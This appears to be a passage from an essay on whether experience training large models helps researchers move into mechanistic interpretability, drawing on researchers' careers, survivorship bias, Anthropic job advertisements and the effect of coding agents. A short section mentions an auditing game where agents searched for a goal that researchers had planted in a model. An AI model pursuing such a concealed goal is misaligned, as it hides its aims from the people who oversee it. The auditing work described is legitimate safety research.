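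Some researchers worked on training and interpretability in the same period rather than moving from one to the other. ML Anthology's list of Gabriel Goh's publications shows that in 2021 he co-wrote both *Curve Circuits*, a study of how an image network detects curves, and the paper introducing CLIP, a large model that links images and text. In 2024 he helped with the GPT-4 autoencoder. Because his work in the two areas overlapped, it is hard to tell which skills he carried from one to the other.

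### Mathematicians, physicists and a neuroscientist

In a 2023 recruiting post, Chris Olah wrote that most members of Anthropic's interpretability team had earlier careers in other fields. He named physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. He wanted applicants with deep scientific or engineering experience who had already done something serious in interpretability, such as replicating a published result. He didn't list large-scale training, although some of the software engineers may have done it.

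Neel Nanda describes his career in *About Me*. He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, interned in quantitative finance, and then spent a year interning at AI safety organisations. He joined Olah's team at Anthropic, left to do independent research, and now leads the team at Google DeepMind. Besides his work on modular addition, he created TransformerLens, a library many researchers use to inspect language models. Before entering the field, he had recorded ten hours of revision lectures on linear algebra and other university mathematics, which probably prepared him better for reading weight matrices than training models would have.

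Joshua Batson, who leads the work on circuits at Anthropic, also trained in pure mathematics. He then worked on genomics and computational microscopy at a biology research institute, according to the host who introduced his Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Adam Jermyn has a doctorate in astronomy and was a research fellow in computational astrophysics until 2022. In 2023, he and Batson were two of the five joint first authors of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the study that trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer. MATS describes Tom Dupré la Tour, second author of OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder study, as a core developer of scikit-learn from 2015 to 2022. Scikit-learn is a library of mostly classical machine-learning methods, so he knew the statistics and the software, but it isn't a tool for training large language models.

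Jack Lindsey says in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast interview with his father, that he took a doctorate in computational neuroscience, where he modelled recordings of animals' brain activity to work out how the brain performs and learns tasks. When his father asked how studying animal brains qualified him to understand language models, he replied, "I'm not sure it does". He added that he still asks the same sort of question, about how large numbers of simple units together produce a behaviour. He moved largely because neuroscience was too hard. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons for a limited time and has to persuade the animal to cooperate, while Lindsey can record every neuron in Claude and repeat any task as often as he likes.

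Lindsey mentions one gap in his knowledge, which is in cybersecurity rather than training. He audits new models before release as part of his job, and the model Anthropic announced in April 2026 used operating-system tricks he didn't recognise. He said that learning enough cybersecurity to follow what it had done was one of the harder parts of his work.

He was also second author of *Circuit Tracing*, which a former neuroscientist and a former fine-tuner produced with many colleagues. The pair later mentored the two Anthropic fellows who built a public library for finding circuits. The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 26 authors with even more mixed backgrounds, including Ameisen, Henighan, Lindsey, Batson and Jermyn. People without training experience have clearly done important work, but many did it alongside colleagues who had plenty of that experience.

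The categories also overlap. Henighan has a doctorate in physics, for which he used an X-ray laser to study how atoms move in solids. Three of Anthropic's seven founders also have physics doctorates, including Jared Kaplan, who was a physics professor before he worked on scaling laws. If Henighan is good at interpretability, the reason could be his work on scaling laws, his physics training, or neither.

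Olah told 80,000 Hours that his early contributions were mostly clear illustrations of difficult ideas. He was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two. He advises others to look for useful combinations of skills that few people have. His example suggests that a training engineer who learns to analyze circuits is valuable partly because most people in the field can do only one of the two. Such engineers would become less unusual as more made the same move.

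### An account of getting stuck

There seems to be no published first-person account by someone who trained large models, tried circuit work and gave it up. The frankest description of struggling in mechanistic interpretability is Daniel Tan's *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, from late 2024, but Tan doesn't mention a background in large-scale training.

Tan had been very hopeful about circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. At a hackathon, he built a tool for displaying them, then worked on extending the method during the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. The results were modest, and he came to suspect that existing autoencoders weren't good enough to reveal circuits. He also looked for the circuit behind refusals in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and found little of interest. After six months, he wrote, "I just didn't get very far".

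Tan blamed a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but didn't mention engineering skill. He thought the biggest problem was motivation, because he wanted to know about models' goals and beliefs and didn't care much about improving methods for decomposing matrices.

At least one of his disappointments had more to do with the tools than with him. Other researchers later confirmed that autoencoders trained on a base model, one not yet tuned to act as an assistant, fail to capture the direction associated with refusal. Developers usually add refusal after pretraining, so someone who had fine-tuned models to refuse requests might have suspected this sooner. That experience could have saved him time, although he doesn't say so himself.

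Tan also asked whether the skills transfer in the other direction. He wasn't sure he had learned much from interpretability about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast research code. He had learned to avoid fooling himself and to get to a graph quickly. He pointed out that this was a sample of one. In his main projects, he studied models that other people had already trained, so he had little chance to learn how to train one.

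He then joined another MATS stream, where he expected to study how models behave without relying on a theory of their internals. He said he made the change because of the difficulties he had described. Most job changes come without an explanation, and an unexplained change isn't evidence of failure. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, has worked on reinforcement learning, multimodal models and large training runs, and says he moved between projects "as demand dictates". He also co-wrote the Claude 3 Sonnet study, yet he lists interpretability as an interest outside his day-to-day work. People can contribute to a paper without having changed fields, and can leave a subject because their employer needs them elsewhere. When Nanda announced that his group was turning away from ambitious reverse engineering, the whole team changed approach, whatever its members had done before.

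Mentors see more of the failures than readers do. By 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours counted seven doing important work at leading AI companies, plus several in government. The count doesn't separate former model trainers from the others, and the mentees it leaves out haven't necessarily failed. Nanda's warning about relearning instincts also comes from his mentoring.

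### Who gets counted

Ameisen's career refutes the idea that years of improving models make a person unfit for circuit work, and Nanda's shows that nobody has to run a large training job first. Careers like these are good evidence of what is possible but much worse evidence of how much a training background helps on average, partly because successful people are more likely to write about their careers.

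Suppose that 100 former model trainers and 100 physicists try interpretability, and that half of the trainers succeed but only a quarter of the physicists do. Suppose also that 40 per cent of those who succeed publish an account of it, compared with 4 per cent of those who fail. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a reader could miss:

| | Successes published | Failures published | Apparent success rate |
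|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 20 | 2 | 91 per cent |
| Physicists | 10 | 3 | 77 per cent |

Researchers who moved from training are twice as likely to succeed as the other group, but the published accounts make the two groups look fairly similar. If nobody wrote about their failures, both groups would appear to succeed every time.

Employers also select who makes the move. Anthropic had already hired the people Ameisen saw change teams, and presumably wouldn't have let them move if it expected them to do badly. Olah's list of backgrounds may mislead in the opposite direction. A team could be mostly former scientists because scientists are better at interpretability, because more of them applied, or because Anthropic's trainers were too busy training Claude. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing who applied and who was turned down.

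People also tend to end up on projects that suit them. Henighan, Hernandez, Wu and Gao all worked on questions about scale, data or training large dictionaries. A manager who needed to train an autoencoder on GPT-4 would choose people who had trained GPT models. Their success on these projects is good evidence that training skill helps with training, but weaker evidence that it helps with interpreting the features afterwards. Gao's work on small circuits and Ameisen's attribution graphs are more informative, because both involved explaining a computation as well as training.

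Luck and timing matter too. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he entered a tiny field just as it began to grow, and that people who do this can quickly become some of its most experienced members, largely regardless of how good they are. He became head of his team at DeepMind when its previous leader unexpectedly stepped down a few months after he arrived. Henighan and Olah both joined Anthropic early. Someone with the same skills starting today would face far more competition.

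The dozen or so careers described here are also too few for a proper experiment, which would need about 80 people per group, and they were not chosen at random.

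## What interpretability teams hire for as AI agents take over coding

Job advertisements avoid a bias in published careers, which mostly belong to people who succeeded, because employers write them before knowing who will do well. However, employers list qualities they would like as well as ones they need, and they want the work to sound important. Anthropic's advertisements are the most useful to compare. Its interpretability team has advertised the same two jobs since April 2024, when it had 17 members, about a third of the field by Anthropic's own estimate.

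### Scientist and engineer

Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (2026), listed in July, has little in common with the research engineer advertisement that Anthropic rewrote the same year:

| | Research scientist | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Past work | A strong record of scientific research in any field | 5 to 10 or more years of building software |
| Interpretability | Some work already done | Curiosity about it |
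| Programming | Familiarity with Python | High proficiency in at least one language, and productive use of Python |
| Main duties | Reverse-engineering algorithms, running experiments, analysing features and circuits | Building training and inference systems, removing bottlenecks, making tools for researchers |
| Experience with large models | Not mentioned | An advantage |
| Salary | $350,000 to $850,000 | $315,000 to $560,000 |

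Neither job requires the applicant to have trained a large model. A physicist who has replicated an interpretability result could apply for the scientist job, and a database engineer with no research experience could apply for the engineering job. A capabilities researcher's publications should count as research "in any field", but they would still need to do some interpretability work before applying as a scientist, though not before applying as an engineer.

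Anthropic tells engineers that training dictionaries resembles pretraining, but it also describes work that a pretraining engineer may not have done. The team runs its own inference system, which lets researchers edit a model's activations while it produces an answer. The team also prefers to fix a large bottleneck and move on rather than keep "squeezing the last 0.1%" out of the hardware. Long runs encourage a different habit, because a 1 per cent gain in speed would have saved about 2,800 GPU-hours on SmolLM3's main run but saves about a minute on a two-hour job.

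### How the engineer's job changed

In 2024 the two jobs were much closer. Anthropic gave engineers four duties: building infrastructure, running experiments, developing ways to reverse-engineer models and communicating results. Anthropic gave scientists the same four in a different order. It told both groups that it had no boundaries between engineering and research. Since then, it has kept its list of what makes a good scientist but has changed the engineering job twice:

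| | 2024 | Anthropic, January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software experience | "Significant" | 5 to 10 or more years | 5 to 10 or more years |
| Research experience | Not mentioned | Some, in empirical AI research | Not required |
| Role in experiments | Design and run them | Implement and analyse them | Build the systems that researchers run them on |
| Reverse-engineering models | Develop methods for it | Not a listed duty | Not a listed duty |

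So engineers can now enter without research experience, but their job involves less interpretation. The roles of scientist and engineer still overlap in practice. Anthropic still wants scientists who see research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin", and its company-wide recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, claims that all of Anthropic's papers have engineers among the authors, often listed first.

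In 2024 Anthropic also gave engineers an unusually strong reason to apply. Its dictionary work on a one-layer transformer had convinced it that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". This was only partly right, because although engineering soon got dictionaries working on Claude 3 Sonnet, it didn't settle which sparsity penalty to use, whether a compound feature was real, or what the unexplained part of an activation contained. In the rewritten advertisement, Anthropic claims only that engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck as the research has matured.

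Anthropic has since created another job of this kind. Its *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* role, from August 2026, is for an early member of a new infrastructure group. The engineer will build secure environments where researchers can experiment on the weights of frontier models, protect private data, schedule work on large fleets of AI chips and manage petabytes of research data. A petabyte is about 23 times what Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic would like applicants to know about cloud systems, security, storage or scheduling, and again requires no research experience. Experience running a large training cluster would help an applicant, but so would other infrastructure experience, such as running a bank's servers.

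### What newcomers usually lack

Sam Zimmerman of Anthropic wrote a guide for applicants in April 2025, *So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?* He finds that people from engineering often need to learn machine learning fundamentals and get used to the particular difficulties of basic science. People from universities often haven't worked with large, complicated codebases or in fast-moving teams. He suggests that they fix bugs in established open-source projects, where experienced developers will comment on their code.

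A capabilities researcher from a large company fits neither description, because they already know machine learning and have worked in a big codebase with other people. The main gap left from Zimmerman's list is basic science, where the important questions often have no clear answer yet. Olah and Jermyn also worried about this gap.

At least one project at Anthropic needs both interpretability and pretraining skills. In April 2024 Olah and Jermyn announced a working group on transformer designs that would be easier to interpret. One obstacle is layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the residual stream and makes it harder to trace what each component contributed. The interpretability team had put a lot of effort into removing it. But any replacement has to work in training, so Anthropic placed the group in both the interpretability and pretraining teams. The project still appears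 in the July 2026 advertisement for scientists. A pretraining engineer who can judge whether a change will make a large run unstable could help from the first week.

### A month of basics and a higher bar

Independent research has a much lower entry requirement. In his advice to beginners from September 2025, Nanda allows at most a month for the basics, or about 200 working hours. By the end, a newcomer should be able to:

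- code a simple transformer from scratch
- patch activations and train a linear probe
- find the inputs that activate a feature most strongly
- use a sparse autoencoder that somebody else has trained

He tells beginners not to worry about training autoencoders. He advises them to spend the next two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each, then try projects of a week or two and drop most of them. Someone who trains transformers for a living could skip much of the first month, but probably not the small projects.

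Nanda warns that this preparation is often enough for a university lab but not for most companies, where a researcher shares a large codebase with hundreds of others. Learning to work in one takes much longer than a month. He says weak engineering is among the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind turns down otherwise promising researchers. He uses "engineering" to mean navigating a large codebase, designing complex software and writing code that others can maintain.

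This is probably the most valuable thing a capabilities researcher from a large company brings to an application, and it has little to do with loss curves or learning rates. Any experienced software engineer also has it, though a researcher who trained models alone at a university may not.

Goodfire seems to value the same sort of skill, since it advertised jobs in its account of collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. According to Nanda, the company was also hiring for product work and basic research.

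Nanda thinks engineering is only part of what interpretability managers look for. He considers finished projects the best evidence because they are hard to fake. They show whether an applicant can choose a problem, design an experiment and doubt their own results. If the record is good enough, he says, interviews may only need to confirm that the applicant can code and has no obvious failings.

### Who gets into the programmes

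Mentoring programmes also select on applicants' past research. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda describes his ideal application as one that teaches him something new. The applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the result clearly. He values technical skill, but also clear writing, taste, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism.

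People who get into MATS and similar programmes range from undergraduates to people in mid-career, including a handful of professors. Some have never done interpretability before, while others have more than a year's experience. Nanda says complete beginners in his stream often publish a paper at a leading conference within a few months. Anthropic describes its fellowship for AI research and engineering as open to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience".

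The varied backgrounds of the people admitted show that applicants don't need to have trained a large model. A programme would have to publish acceptance rates by background to show whether that experience improves an applicant's chances. For example, if a programme admitted 30 of 100 former model trainers and 30 of 600 other applicants, each group would make up half of those admitted, even though the trainers were six times as likely to get in.

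### Code for a few dollars

Nanda noticed an improvement in his MATS scholars well before most of these advertisements appeared. In September 2025 he wrote that the scholars of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed much of the improvement to better language models. The models helped the scholars most with code. Stronger applicants or Nanda's own practice as a mentor could explain part of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much the models contributed.

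In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said language models were very good at lowering the barriers to a new field. He thought they performed at about the level of a junior colleague and were still poor at expert work. He would let a coding agent write a whole program if he never meant to build on it. When code quality mattered, he preferred a tool that kept the programmer closer to the code. He told people learning to program to write the code themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't understand it.

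Agents have become much more capable since then, and starting a project has become very cheap. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote that building an interpretability tool or beginning research often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They were introducing a public catalogue of tools, papers and replications, because people were producing so many that others had trouble finding them.

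Code written by AI agents can still produce a wrong result that looks right. Nanda gives the example of conversation formats, which differ between open models. Using the wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, so the program runs and the plots look reasonable, but the conclusions are about a model that was reading garbled input. He recommends checking the model's scores against the developer's published ones. People who fine-tune models do this routinely, so their training habit protects against an error that an agent could easily make.

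Employers still test whether people can code. Anthropic's technical interviews include live coding exercises, though candidates can look things up and need to know only basic syntax and standard libraries.

### Agents that do the research

Agents can already do some interpretability work from start to finish. In the auditing game described earlier, agents sometimes found the model's hidden goal, especially when researchers pooled the findings of many agents. In a day, one of Nanda's scholars used GPT-5 to build a working agent that looks for differences between two versions of a model.

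Researchers planted the goal in the auditing game, so anyone can measure how often an agent finds it. Agents should also do well on other projects with a trustworthy score, because they can try a method, check the score and try again. Capabilities researchers spend much of their time working this way.

Interpretability researchers often have no such score, or have one that can mislead them, as happened with the tanh penalty. An agent optimising a misleading score would reach wrong results faster than a person could.

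Choosing what to work on may be harder for agents to learn. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Writing and debugging an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours. Deciding which project to drop may take weeks to give feedback, and coming up with good research ideas may take months. He was describing people, but slow feedback could also hold back a model's training, because each attempt would take so long to score.

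Nanda also finds that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one. With a coding agent, a novice could discover that a direction is bad in days instead of months, or could produce many plots in support of the bad direction.

### Cheap execution or larger experiments

If agents can write the code, launch the run and plot the result, a capabilities researcher may lose much of the head start that Ameisen described, and judgement about what to test may become more valuable. But agents may also make larger experiments possible, which would make it more valuable to know how to run them.

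Both can be true, depending on the project. Suppose that agents write code ten times as fast as people and change nothing else. With invented numbers, two ten-day projects might change like this:

| Days spent on | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing code | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
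| Running and repairing large jobs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 6.4 |

In the small project, judgement now takes 73 per cent of the time, up from 40. In the large one, running jobs takes 63 per cent, also up from 40. Someone who could halve the time lost to failed jobs would now shorten the large project by nearly a third, compared with a fifth before.

Agents may also make large projects larger. An agent could write the settings for 50 versions of a cross-layer transcoder in an afternoon. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,800 GPU-hours, so training all 50 would take 190,000, more than Hugging Face used for all its ablations and debugging for SmolLM3. A pretraining engineer would test most of the 50 at a small fraction of full size, extrapolate from the results, and stop a failing run on its first day.

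This advantage will shrink if agents learn to run large jobs as well as they write code. Nanda expects deep engineering skill to be much harder to automate than shallow skill. His prediction is more than a year old, but Anthropic's hiring gives it some support. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding agents, yet it told applicants in 2026 that its interpretability research was still limited by engineering.

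Anthropic's salaries fit the first reading slightly better. In January 2026 it offered scientists and engineers on the team the same range, up to $560,000. By July the top of the scientists' range had risen to $850,000, while the rewritten engineering advertisement still listed $560,000. But the top of a range depends on the most senior person a company hopes to attract, and scientists could already earn more in 2024, when their range went up to $600,000 and the engineers' went up to $520,000.

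The engineering shortage that Anthropic describes is also narrower than large-model training. Anthropic wants people who can keep big jobs stable, move petabytes of activations and share chips among many researchers and their agents. Those needs include distributed computing and data pipelines, but not comparing runs by score. An agent that can launch runs and read the results could take over much of that comparison work.
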